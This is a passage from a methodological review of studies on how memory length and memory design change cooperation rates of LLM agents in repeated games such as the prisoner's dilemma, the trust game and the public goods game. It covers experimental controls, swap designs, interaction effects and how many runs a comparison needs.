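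The choice of opponent weakens the test further. Against a player that always defects, the last three rounds show the same pattern as the last thirteen, so cutting the history barely changes the information in it. The edits would matter if the opponent had a mixed record. The experimenter should then use only runs with memory on, and subtract the change in the control group from the change in each edited group. As it stands, the study doesn't show whether editing memory has an effect.

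### When both players are copies of one model

In self-play, lengthening the memory window changes both the agent and its partner. The partner's behaviour then changes the agent's record, so the final rate reflects both seeing more rounds and facing a different opponent. Liu and colleagues partly separated these effects by pairing agents with different memories. In the trust game, an agent with a two-round window played against a copy with an 80-round window.

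| Cooperation rate (%) | Short memory, mixed pair | Long memory, mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.0 | 17.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.2 | 12.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 32.3 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.5 |

Pairing a long-memory agent with a short-memory one is a better comparison than running two separate sets of games, because both players take part in the same events but see different amounts of that history. The long-memory agent cooperated less in all five pairs. The partner's memory also mattered, as Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51.2% of the time when both players had short memories but only 38.0% when its partner had a long one.

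However, the short-memory agent was always Player 1, and Liu and colleagues describe the payoffs as depending on the player's role. One role earns 20 by betraying a cooperator, while the other earns only 6, less than the 10 for mutual cooperation. Some of the gap could therefore come from the role. The game also may not have run as described. The described outcomes give the two players at most 20 points combined, or an average of 10 each, yet Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has an average payoff of 10.03 with 80 rounds. Either that average covers only one player or the real payoffs were different. In either case, swapping the roles in half of the runs would keep role from biasing the comparison.

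In the three-player public goods game, the claim is that a single agent with a long memory draws the others into a cycle of punishment. The results for two of the five models fit this claim well. GPT-OSS-20B agents cooperated 47.4% of the time when all three had short memories and 28.2% when one had a long memory. Cooperation among Mistral-7B agents fell from 76.3% to 61.8% under the same change. For Gemma-3-12B the drop was within the noise, and Llama-3.3-70B agents almost always cooperated, whatever the mix of memory lengths. For Llama-4-Scout-17B, cooperation rose from 82.6% with three short memories to 90.1% with one short and two long.

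Self-play also makes immunity to long memory hard to interpret. Five of the supposedly immune combinations are in the prisoner's dilemma, where the cooperation rate is 100% at nearly every memory window that includes any history. The agents may be forgiving, but these games could hardly test that, because even an 80-round record contained almost no defections to forgive.

Liu and colleagues argue that the stable models notice defection and override it, because some mention it in up to about 90% of their reasoning texts. But an agent can mention defection without having seen any. In one published example, Llama-4-Scout-17B has a history of perfect cooperation and still considers what would happen if one player undercut the other. Testing immunity requires a history that contains defections or a partner that defects.

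### Reasoning before the move

Liu and colleagues reran all combinations with an instruction to output only the action, instead of the usual request for brief reasoning. With 80 rounds of history in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it. That is the largest difference at 80 rounds, and the published comparison shows the most affected game for each model. With shorter histories, the difference can be larger and in the opposite direction. With 20 rounds of history in the traveler's dilemma, Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated 100% of the time with written reasoning and 0.6% without it. Across all 28 combinations at 80 rounds, cooperation averaged about 10 percentage points higher without reasoning; it was higher in 17, equal in 7 and lower in 4.

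The claim that reasoning amplifies the memory curse is about the size of the decline as history grows, so the change from two to 80 rounds is a better measure than the level at 80 rounds. In the 18 declining combinations, the average fall is 42 points with written reasoning and 27 without. Almost all of this difference comes from five of the seven models, whose average fall shrinks from 32 points to 8 without reasoning. For the two GPT-OSS models, the average fall is 59 points with reasoning and 57 without.

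A likely reason is that OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, and an instruction to output only an action may not stop them. The condition would then have removed the reasoning in five models, but only the visible explanation in the other two. Experimenters who want to switch reasoning off should check how many tokens the model generates rather than rely on the instruction.

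A flat line without reasoning doesn't always mean that cooperation stayed high. Gemma-3-12B showed no decline in the public goods game because it contributed 0% of the time at every window except three rounds, where it contributed 79.2% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B has a similar outlier in the trust game, with 60.9% at three rounds and 100% at every other window with any history. Both figures are close to the results with reasoning at the same window (71.0% and 50.8%), so the three-round runs may have used the wrong prompt. Anyone reusing the no-reasoning results should leave out the three-round column.

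Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of forward-looking reasoning. They counted words such as "future" and "reputation" in the reasoning texts and compared them with words about risk and the past. At 80 rounds, the forward-looking share was 0.504 in the combinations they call immune and 0.340 in the others. But the words about risk and the past include "pattern" and "consistently", so a remark that both players have consistently cooperated counts as backward-looking, and longer histories give agents more opportunity to make such remarks. Agents that are about to defect also have less reason to write about mutual benefit, so the word counts may reflect the decision to defect rather than its cause.

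To test the explanation more directly, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 reasoning texts from the public goods game, chosen for forward-looking content. The training adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed. With 80 rounds of history, cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in the public goods game, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma, even though the training included no examples from the last two games.

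It is less certain whether the training taught the model to think ahead or to cooperate. Liu and colleagues selected texts for forward-looking reasoning, regardless of the action each led to, but they acknowledge that 98% of the selected texts ended in cooperation. Even with a two-round memory window, training sharply raised cooperation, from 37.8% to 92.1% in the trust game, which looks more like a general push towards cooperation than protection against a long record. A useful control would be to train another copy of the model on cooperative texts that contain no forward-looking reasoning. It would also help to test the tuned model against a persistent defector, because two agents that always cooperate get a perfect score in self-play whatever they remember.

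### When one remembered encounter reduces cooperation

In 24 of the 28 combinations that Liu and colleagues tested, agents cooperated more when they remembered one round than when they remembered none. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, found the opposite with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. They placed 100 agents on a two-dimensional plane, where each agent played the prisoner's dilemma with everyone within a certain distance and could move after every step. Each prompt included scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, and the most recent encounters with each neighbour, with a memory length of zero to three encounters. They ran the simulation ten times for each memory length, with 500 steps per run.

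| Encounters remembered per neighbour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate (%) | 89.9 | 26.0 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| Average number of neighbours | 17.6 | 3.75 | 2.65 | 2.48 |

"No memory" meant different things in the two studies. In the repeated games, an agent with a zero-round window knew nothing about what its partner had done. In the swarm, an agent with no memory still saw whether each neighbour was currently cooperating or defecting. It also saw its own current choice and its cumulative score, which roughly summarises how others have treated it so far.

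The swarm's zero-memory condition may therefore be closer to a one-round window than to a zero-round one. If so, the studies agree that agents often cooperate when they see only the latest choices, and that more history tends to reduce cooperation. This explanation is untested. If it is right, hiding the neighbours' current choices from swarm agents without memory should reduce their cooperation to well below 90%.

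Even then, it wouldn't explain the size of the drop. In the prisoner's dilemma runs of Liu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B dropped 7 points and Mistral-7B dropped 3 when memory went from one round to two, and the other five models did not drop. Gemini dropped 64 points in the swarm when it could remember one encounter. Several other differences could contribute. In the swarm, each player loses a point for mutual defection, before the adjustment for distance, while an agent with no neighbours loses nothing, so moving away is a sensible response to a bad record. Agents that could remember two or three encounters had fewer neighbours than the roughly 3.1 they would have if scattered at random.

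The personality scores may also have contributed to the drop. With one remembered encounter, an agent's cooperation rate had a correlation of 0.55 with agreeableness and −0.23 with neuroticism. The experimenters drew the scores the same way at every memory length, so the scores can't explain the drop on their own, but they could have amplified it. The prompt also asked agents to explain their decisions in terms of their personality and past interactions, which may have encouraged anxious characters to dwell on a defection. The 26.0% figure is therefore a result about Gemini with a particular set of character descriptions. Repeating the sweep without the scores would show how much of the drop depends on them.

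Hishiki and colleagues also ran the experiment with Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, and found the reverse trend. Gemma's cooperation rate rose from 27.9% without memory to 56.4%, 63.0% and 76.6% with memory of one, two and three encounters. The low rate without memory counts against the explanation above, because Gemma agents could see their neighbours' current choices and still mostly defected. Hishiki and colleagues conclude that the two models interpret the same kind of memory in opposite ways. This difference needs confirming before anyone cites it as established, including by checking how the code handles replies it can't parse. A small model may make more formatting errors on longer prompts, and if the code counted those replies as cooperation, the measured rate would rise with memory.

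The evidence for opposite interpretations comes from an analysis of tone. Software rated the sentences in which agents mentioned the past from −1 to +1. Gemini's average fell from about +0.85 without memory to −0.45 with memory of three encounters, while Gemma's began at about −0.65 and moved towards neutral as memory increased. But Gemini agents with longer memories also lived among more defectors, and Gemma agents among fewer, so the sentences may have been accurate. Hishiki and colleagues tried to address this by analysing only the first 30 steps, where both trends were weaker but still present. However, 30 steps are enough for the groups to have had different experiences. Testing whether one model describes the past more negatively than another requires giving both the same history.

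## Comparing models with memory held fixed

In a comparison between models, "the same memory" can mean an identical recorded past or at least four other things, each suited to a different question.

| What stays the same | What a gap between models then measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, such as "show the last 20 rounds" | The total effect of changing the model in that system | The models fill the memory with different events |
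| The token budget | Behaviour at equal prompt length | Equal lengths can hold unequal amounts of information |
| The recorded past (replayed history) | How each model responds to the same events | A model might never have produced those events itself |
| The outside model that writes all summaries and reflections | How each model acts on notes from one source | The writer's judgement reaches every agent |
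| The effort spent on tuning each model's own memory | What each model does at its best | Someone has to decide what "best" means |

### What each kind of control isolates

The comparisons between models described so far all hold the memory rule fixed. This suits a developer who wants to know what will happen if they replace the model and change nothing else. But the rule only determines how past play is turned into text, so models under the same rule can still see different histories. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *The Memory Curse*, compared 21 checkpoints, or saved versions, from seven families of open-weight models. Each family contributed a pretrained version, a version fine-tuned on demonstrations, and a version further optimised for preferences or rewards. Copies of each checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds and saw either the last two rounds or the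 last 40. Changing the checkpoint therefore also changed the partners and the history, so a difference between checkpoints under the same rule includes the effects of their early moves on later play.

A fixed token budget limits each model to the same number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Models divide text differently, so 2,000 tokens might hold 80 rounds for one model and 70 for another. The difference can be larger if the models write their own notes. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, take notes on scripted histories with a limit of 160 KiB. Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence that later questions required, in about 143 KiB. Llama's kept 64.5%, in about 159 KiB. An experimenter who uses a budget should measure how much of the relevant evidence the notes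 keep, for example by counting how many of a partner's defections they mention.

Replayed history removes differences in the events. The procedure is short:

1. Build a set of records, some cooperative, some hostile and some mixed.
2. Put the same record into each model's prompt, with the same round number and the same instructions.
3. Ask for one move, many times, and never add the answer to the record.
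4. Compare the models record by record before averaging anything.

Liu, Du and colleagues ran tests of this kind with records they had constructed and with records saved from earlier games. They found that the checkpoints' choices depended on whether the instructions described a final round or possible future interaction, so studies need to control the instructions as carefully as the record. In the self-play games, the model wrote a rationale before it chose, but most of the replay tests required only an action. Since written reasoning can change cooperation a great deal, cooperation rates from the replays and the games aren't directly comparable.

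The main problem with a replay is that the record includes the agent's own moves. If a model almost never defects, a record that shows it defecting five times puts it in a situation it would rarely create. Its next move may then have little to do with how it behaves in its own games. Using both constructed records and records saved from each model's games shows how much this matters. A single move also can't show what happens over the next 50 rounds. To measure that, the experimenter can have each model continue from the record against a scripted partner, such as one that always copies the model's last move.

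If agents use summaries or reflections, models can still write different things about identical events. Using one outside model to write all the memories removes that difference, although the choice of writer can affect the results. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) replaced Llama-3.1-8B with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the writer and kept the earlier session and the answering model the same. With a memory based on summaries, the score on arithmetic problems rose from 0.38 to 0.88. With a memory that extracts separate facts, the arithmetic score fell from 0.25 to 0.12, although the score on logic problems rose. Sonnet, the stronger writer, also put more invented numbers into the extracted facts, 32.4 per memory compared with Llama's 25.6.

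An outside writer can also pass on its own opinions. *Rosetta Memory* (2026), a paper on memory shared between different models, lists cases in which notes preserved the source model's uncertainty or copied its final answer, and recommends recording neutral evidence instead of conclusions. In a repeated game, the writer would record "your partner defected in rounds 4 and 9" and leave out "your partner is unreliable". Repeating the comparison with a second writer is an easy way to check whether the ranking of the models depends on the first.

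Any shared setup may suit one model better than another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three commercial models on retail customer-service tasks under four scaffolds (the prompts and code around a model). Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task under three scaffolds and by three tasks under the fourth. GPT-4o tied with Haiku under one scaffold, tied with Sonnet under another and came last under a third. The models differed by only a few tasks, so their exact order means little, but the changes between scaffolds show why a researcher might prefer to tune the memory separately for each model.

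In a social dilemma, however, tuning each model's memory window for cooperation partly decides the result in advance. In the trust game of Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B both reach 100% cooperation at their best window of one round, but they differ by more than 40 points at every window of two or more rounds. Tuning for the agent's own payoff is easier to defend, because that is the goal the prompt gives it. Each model should get the same number of tuning trials, and the final measurement should use fresh seeds, because the best of nine noisy results is partly luck.

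### Swapping the writer and the reader

In a swap design, model A acts on memories that model B wrote, and the reverse. Together with the two cases in which each model uses its own memories, this gives four conditions. Let $Y(r,w)$ be the result when model $r$ reads what model $w$ wrote. The gap between the two models as built then splits into two parts:

$$Y(A,A)-Y(B,B)=\underbrace{Y(A,A)-Y(B,A)}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{Y(B,A)-Y(B,B)}_{\text{effect through writing}}$$

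The direct effect is the difference between two models' results when both read the same memories, and the effect through writing is the difference in one model's results when it reads memories written by each model. One can also calculate the direct effect with B's memories and the writing effect with A as the reader. If the two versions of an effect are close, their average is a fair summary. If not, a study should report both.

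Goyal and Ray ran all four conditions with 48 scripted histories and 160 factual questions about each. The answers were random codes, so neither model could have learned them in training.

| Accuracy (%) | Notes written by Llama | Notes written by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama reads | 37.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen reads | 33.9 | 47.2 |

When each model reads its own notes, Qwen scores 9.6 points higher than Llama. When both read the same notes, Qwen scores slightly lower, by 3.7 points on Llama's notes and 0.3 on Qwen's. Compared with Llama's notes, Qwen's notes raise accuracy by 9.9 points when Llama reads them and by 13.3 when Qwen does. On average, the direct effect is −2.0 points and the effect through writing is +11.6, so Qwen's whole advantage comes from the notes it writes. Qwen scored 91% and Llama 71% when both read the full history instead of notes, so Qwen is not a poor reader in general.

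The same data also show how an average can hide a writing effect. Goyal and Ray had planned to test whether a model performs worse with inherited notes than with its own. Qwen did much worse with Llama's notes and Llama did much better with Qwen's, so the average change across both directions was only about −1.5%. Shah et al. (2025), in *Exploring the Pre-Conditions for Memory-Learning Agents*, also found a large writing effect. Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models gained little from memories they had written themselves, but memories from a strong GPT model raised their success by 64–87%.

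A model in a cooperation study can play the earlier rounds, write about them, or choose the next move, and the study has to separate these three roles. The experimenter can give every model the same game logs, have each one write reflections and summaries from every log, and then have each one choose its next move from each set of notes. If the agents use only a history window, there are no notes to swap, but model A can still take over a game that model B has played. The experimenter can then split the difference in cooperation between the models into the effect of the current player and the effect of the record left by the earlier player.

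If A's notes are in the first person and include a plan such as "I will defect next round", B may carry out that plan. The cooperation rate would then show a large writing effect but provide little evidence of how B interprets past events. Running the swap with and without stated plans helps separate B's use of A's plans from its interpretation of those events.

A transplant experiment with a single model suggests that memory can strongly affect how agents behave in social simulations. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran 50 agents on simulated social-media platforms, all using Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each agent had a fixed persona and wrote its own memory. In a separate world, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and exchanged either its memory or its persona with those of 20 ordinary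 agents. Both transplants moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the donor on a battery of personality measures, and the memory transplant moved it slightly farther. When they exchanged two agents' memories and conversation state and restarted the world, the recipient behaved like the donor from its next turn.

All 20 pairs shared the same authoritarian agent, which was an extreme case, and the battery did not measure cooperation. Still, the experiment gives a reason to expect that a model will take on some of another model's behaviour when it reads that model's reflections. Alisch and colleagues also note that persona and memory are not independent, because the persona influences what the agent writes down. The backbone model influences this too, so it is not independent of memory either.

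*Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* offers a precedent for another split, between the memory mechanism (how an agent stores and retrieves experiences) and its content (the experiences themselves). The study moved agents from programming to mathematics problems and used a 2×2 factorial design, which crossed two versions of the mechanism with two versions of the content. It covered five memory systems and two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. Before collecting results, the researchers registered six checks that the set-up had to pass.

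Moving the memory mechanism to the new domain helped with some memory systems and hurt with others. Moving the stored memories gave little benefit over having no memory, at least when the agents could only read them and not add to them. The weaker model gained up to 15 points and the stronger one up to 7. Because these are maximum gains, they may exaggerate the typical difference between the models, and a weaker model also has more room to improve.

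A cooperation study could cross two memory mechanisms, such as a verbatim window and stored reflections, with a friendly and a hostile past. If reflections lower cooperation only after the hostile past, they probably amplify bad experiences. If they lower it after both, the reflection step may be making agents more suspicious. Running the same four conditions on several models would show whether the effect of reflections differs between models.

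### When the ranking of two models reverses

Swaps and replays require new experiments, but any study that tests several models in several memory configurations already contains the data for a simpler check. These are two of the models that Liu and colleagues tested in the trust game:

| Cooperation rate (%) | 2 rounds shown | 80 rounds shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.7 | 7.3 | −85.4 |
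| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | −3.0 |
| Gap | +54.9 | −27.5 | −82.4 |

The interaction effect is the change in the gap between the models from the short window to the long one, −82.4 points. GPT-OSS-120B cooperates far more than Mistral-7B with the short window and far less with the long one, so the average gap of +13.7 points, a slight lead for GPT-OSS-120B, describes neither condition. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate falls below Mistral-7B's somewhere between a window of ten rounds (57.6% against 39.3%) and one of 20 rounds (14.8% against 37.6%). The published standard deviations imply a standard error of 3 or 4 points for the interaction effect, so variation between runs is very unlikely to explain it.

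Other interactions are harder to interpret because a cooperation rate can't fall below zero. In the same game, Gemma-3-12B's rate fell by 41.7 percentage points between the two windows and GPT-OSS-20B's fell by 25.3. But GPT-OSS-20B started at 28.7%, so its rate could not have fallen by 41.7 points. The two models responded about equally when measured by odds (the number of cooperative decisions for each uncooperative one), which fell by a factor of 10 for Gemma and 11 for GPT-OSS-20B. The reversal between GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-7B remains when rates are converted to odds, because a higher rate always means higher odds.

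### Splitting the variation across seven models

The same idea extends to more models. Write the cooperation rate of model $m$ with memory configuration $h$ as

$$y_{mh}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's own average lies from it, $\beta_h$ is the same for the memory configuration, and $\gamma_{mh}$ is whatever remains, which is the interaction. Squaring each component and adding it up over all the combinations splits the total variation into three shares. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, used this method, with a further term for variation between runs, on five models and five harnesses, which is yet another word for the architecture around a model. On 107 medical tasks, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

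Liu and colleagues do not report a split like this. We calculated the figures below from their average cooperation rates in the trust game.

| Share of variation (%) | Model | Memory | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, 2 and 80 rounds | 58 | 26 | 16 |
| Without Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 17 | 61 | 23 |
| Without GPT-OSS-120B | 74 | 17 | 9 |
| Seven models, 2 and 10 rounds | 85 | 11 | 4 |

With all seven models included, the choice of model seems to matter about twice as much as window length. Without Qwen, window length matters more than three times as much as the model. Qwen cooperated about 98% of the time with both windows, far above the average of 40%. Because the method squares distances from the average, Qwen alone accounts for 73% of the variation between models. Including GPT-OSS-120B lowers the model's share, because its cooperation rate fell further than any other model's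 when the window grew. The model's share stays between 54% and 61% when any one of the other five is left out.

These shares depend on which models and windows are included. More seeds would not make them stable, since variation between runs would account for less than half a percent of the total. A researcher can get almost any answer to "does the model or the memory matter more?" by choosing which ones to include. Researchers should therefore fix the models and windows in advance and report how any share changes when each model is left out.

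Shares of variation are also hard to compare across studies, because the totals include different sources of variation. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for about 1% of the variation across several agent benchmarks. This is much smaller than 16%, but the total includes differences between tasks (about 33%) and between benchmarks (about 26%), which are absent from a calculation on a single game. An average effect can also be small because larger effects in opposite directions partly cancel. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) puts the interaction between scaffold and benchmark at 1.5% of the variation in safety scores, about 3.2 times the scaffold's average effect. Reporting interactions in percentage points for each model and configuration avoids both problems.

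### How many runs a comparison needs

Because the rounds within a run aren't independent, the uncertainty in an average cooperation rate over $R$ runs of $T$ rounds each is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y})\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{round}}}{R\,T}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ measures how much whole runs differ and $\sigma_{\text{round}}$ how much rounds vary within a run. Making runs longer shrinks only the second term, so extra rounds can't replace extra runs.

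The first term can be very large. GPT-OSS-120B's three runs of the traveler's dilemma with 40 rounds of history averaged 34.2% cooperation, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. The standard error is $46.6/\sqrt{3}$, or about 27 points, though it would be about 33 if the published standard deviation was calculated by dividing by the number of runs instead of one less. With three runs and a standard error of 27 points, the usual 95% interval would be 34 ± 116 points, which includes every possible cooperation rate. Treating all 3,000 decisions in three 500-round games as independent would give a standard error of about 0.9 points, roughly 30 times too small.

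To choose the number of runs, the experimenter first decides on the smallest difference $\delta$ that would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, each condition needs about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. An interaction effect of the same size needs twice as many per condition, because its estimate combines the noise of four averages instead of two. For a difference of 10 points:

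| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per condition, simple gap | Runs per condition, interaction effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 8 |
| 20 points | 64 | 128 |
| 45 points | 324 | 648 |

The smallest figures are slightly too low, so a few extra runs would be sensible. The formula also needs a good estimate of $\sigma$, which three pilot runs can't provide. Even if the data are normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate from three runs. With 12 runs, the range is 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate.

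Goyal and Ray ran a pilot with 12 histories, which they left out of the final results. They first calculated that they would need 248 histories to detect a five-point effect. Because that number was so high, they looked for a cause and found a fault in the note-taking set-up, which was keeping only 46% of the evidence that the questions required. Fixing it reduced the variation enough that they needed only 48 histories. A surprisingly large standard deviation in a pilot is therefore worth investigating before paying for more runs.

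Some patterns can be detected only with many runs. Alisch and colleagues ran their 50-agent world ten times from identical starting conditions and found that some pairs of agents formed lasting contacts in several worlds, more often than expected by chance. They could not detect this pattern with five worlds.

Formulas based on averages work badly when most runs end near one of two very different rates. Liu and colleagues mention such a case in a footnote on their fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. In the traveler's dilemma, with windows of 5, 20 and 40 rounds, one or two of eight runs collapsed into undercutting. The average cooperation rate at 20 rounds was 74.4%, but probably none of the runs came close to that rate.

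A plot with one dot per run would show this, and plotting each run over time would also show when the run collapsed. The useful numbers are then the share of runs that collapse and the cooperation rates among runs that do and don't collapse. If a quarter of runs collapse, there is a 42% chance that three runs will include no collapse, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes 11 runs. Distinguishing a model that collapses in 25% of runs from one that collapses in 50% takes about 55 runs of each model.

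Even runs are too small a unit of analysis for claims about a type of model, such as all fine-tuned models. Liu, Du and colleagues ran five seeds for each game setting, but their overall averages count each of the seven model families once. Running a hundred seeds per setting would make the results for those seven families more precise but would add little evidence about other families.

### Agents in real use always have a memory

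One objection to this approach is that nobody deploys an agent without memory, so its behaviour without memory is of no practical interest. Results from the trust game partly support this objection. With no history, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated 5.3% of the time and Mistral-7B 14.5%. With any history, Qwen cooperated at least 90% of the time and Mistral at most about 40%, so ranking the models by their memory-free results would give the wrong order for every other window.

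If agents always have a memory, the memory-free condition should not be treated as the one that counts, but researchers still need to know how the difference between models depends on which memory they have. The interaction effect measures this dependence. A developer who has settled on one memory configuration doesn't need it and can measure the difference between models in that configuration. But developers may later lengthen the window or add reflection, and when they replace the model, the new one is often given notes that the old one wrote. A small interaction effect gives some reason to expect that an earlier comparison will still hold after such a change. If the effect is large enough to reverse the ranking, calling one model "more cooperative" is meaningful only for a specified configuration.

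The central claim of *Coopshift* is that longer memory lowers cooperation more in models trained beyond pretraining than in pretrained ones. Averaged over six two-choice games, going from two visible rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by about 1 point in the pretrained checkpoints, 8 points in the fine-tuned ones and 11 in those with further optimisation. The interaction effects are therefore about 7 and 10 points, and calculating them doesn't require knowing how the models would behave without memory. At each of the two later stages, the decline was larger than in the pretrained version for six of the seven model families.

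The comparison depends on the pretrained checkpoints understanding the game. With 40 visible rounds in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 53–54% of the time, whether helping the others brought a large or small benefit. This is close to chance, and a model that chooses almost at random will barely react to a longer memory or to anything else. The checkpoints cooperated about 87% of the time in a game that rewards joining a shared project, so they were not choosing at random in every game, but a preference for one of the answer labels could also produce that rate. Replaying a clearly friendly and a clearly hostile record, with the answer labels switched in half of the trials, would show whether these checkpoints respond to earlier rounds at all.

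## Checking claims that a model retaliates or forgives

An agent retaliates if it defects because its partner did, and it forgives if it cooperates again while the defection is still in its prompt. Once the defection is no longer in the prompt, renewed cooperation may only reflect the length of the history window. To check a published claim, a reader needs to know how many rounds the game lasted, how many past rounds the agent could see, and whether the researchers varied the number it could see.

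### GPT-4 after a single betrayal

The claim that GPT-4 is unforgiving comes from Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner that defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first round. Its prompt contained the whole game so far, so it included the partner's defection in every later round.

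Akata and colleagues repeated the game with other option labels, cover stories, goals and game lengths, and with points, dollars or coins as payoffs. Across the combinations of labels, order and currency, mutual cooperation stayed at or below 10%, except in two combinations that used coins. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the wording. But none of the checks they list shortened the history GPT-4 could see, so they don't show what it would do if it could no longer see the betrayal. A window of three rounds would have hidden the betrayal from round 5 onward.

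GPT-4 may also have been exploiting its partner rather than punishing it. Each player earned 8 points per round when both cooperated, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10. Because the scripted partner never retaliated, GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting in the last nine rounds, instead of the 72 it would have earned by cooperating. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which looks more like exploitation than punishment.

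However, GPT-4 did start cooperating again when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. In the 2023 preprint of the paper, Akata and colleagues report that this happened in round 3. The betrayal was still in the prompt, so GPT-4 could cooperate despite seeing it.

The experiment therefore supports only the narrow claim that GPT-4 kept defecting against a partner that defected once and then cooperated no matter what GPT-4 did, when GPT-4 had the full record of a short game of known length. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes it as shifting permanently to defection after one bad interaction, though "permanently" meant nine rounds in the main experiment.

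### Random opponents and a ten-round window

By contrast, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, describe two other old models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, as especially forgiving when the opponent defects in fewer than 30% of rounds. They describe Llama 3 as exploitative unless the opponent always cooperates. Each model played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and the researchers repeated each game 100 times. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and the players' running point totals.

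An unforgiving agent can look forgiving if it sees only the last ten rounds. If the opponent defects in 10% of rounds, about 35% of ten-round windows contain no defection. An agent that defects whenever it sees a defection would cooperate in about 38% of a 100-round game, counting the early rounds, when it has fewer than ten rounds to see. If the opponent defects in 20% of rounds, only about 11% of full windows contain no defection, so an agent that cooperates most of the time must often cooperate when it can see a defection.

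Fontana and colleagues found that "always cooperate" described Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 better than any other standard strategy when their opponents cooperated in more than 60% of rounds. Both models seem to have forgiven defections, and the memory window can't explain most of that leniency. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time with any opponent that ever defected, so it was harsher than the window alone would make it.

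The point totals complicate this, because they preserve a trace of old defections. Let $T$ be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, $S$ the cooperator's payoff in that case, and $D$ the number of times a player has defected. Then

$$\text{partner's total}-\text{agent's total}=(T-S)\,(D_{\text{partner}}-D_{\text{agent}})$$

since rounds in which both players make the same move add nothing to the gap. If the partner defects once and the agent never does, the gap remains in the prompt long after the round itself has disappeared. Fontana and colleagues added the totals for a good reason, because Llama 2 was bad at adding up the scores itself. But a study that shows totals gives the agent a small permanent memory alongside the window.

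Fontana and colleagues varied the memory window only against an opponent that always defected. With ten rounds visible, Llama 2 came to defect constantly. With the full history, it started to defect after five to ten rounds, then gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. They chose ten rounds for the main experiment because Llama 2 then did what they considered logical against a constant defector. This is a sensible check that a model can use its history, but it also means they chose the memory configuration partly for the behaviour it produced.

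Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played the same way at every window length in this test. But the opponent always defected, as in the experiment by Monoli and colleagues, so all windows looked alike, and the test provides little evidence of how these models would respond to a mix of cooperation and defection. The claim that Llama 2 is forgiving applies only when it has a ten-round window and a running score.

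### Playing styles in short matches

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, claim that different companies' models have lasting "strategic fingerprints". In their tournaments, the models played short matches of the prisoner's dilemma against each other and against ten classic strategies, and agents that scored well had more copies in the next phase. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperators and punished defectors, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this lowered their scores, and Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving.

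Each prompt showed up to 20 moves from the current match and none from earlier matches. If a move here means a round, the agents nearly always saw the whole match so far. In the tournaments with the longest matches, each round had a 10% chance of being the last, so only about 11% of matches would reach round 22, when round 1 drops out of the prompt. With a 25% chance, about 0.2% would. The researchers didn't vary how much of the match the agents saw.

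The researchers gave all models identical prompts, which makes the comparison fairer, although the sampling temperature differed between companies. OpenAI's models remained more cooperative than Gemini when the expected length of the matches changed. This is a useful robustness check, but it did not vary how much of the past the agents could see.

The evidence is too limited to support claims about whole families of models. The study covers two models each from OpenAI and Google, and its claim about Claude rests on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that took part in one tournament. The almost 32,000 decisions come from seven tournaments, each run once. The study supports the narrower claim that five older models played in different styles when they could see the whole of a short match.

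### Tests on more recent models

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) studied five leading models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They first measured cooperation in a neutral setting, without the game's usual wording. This should make it harder for a model to recognise the game and repeat standard advice about it.

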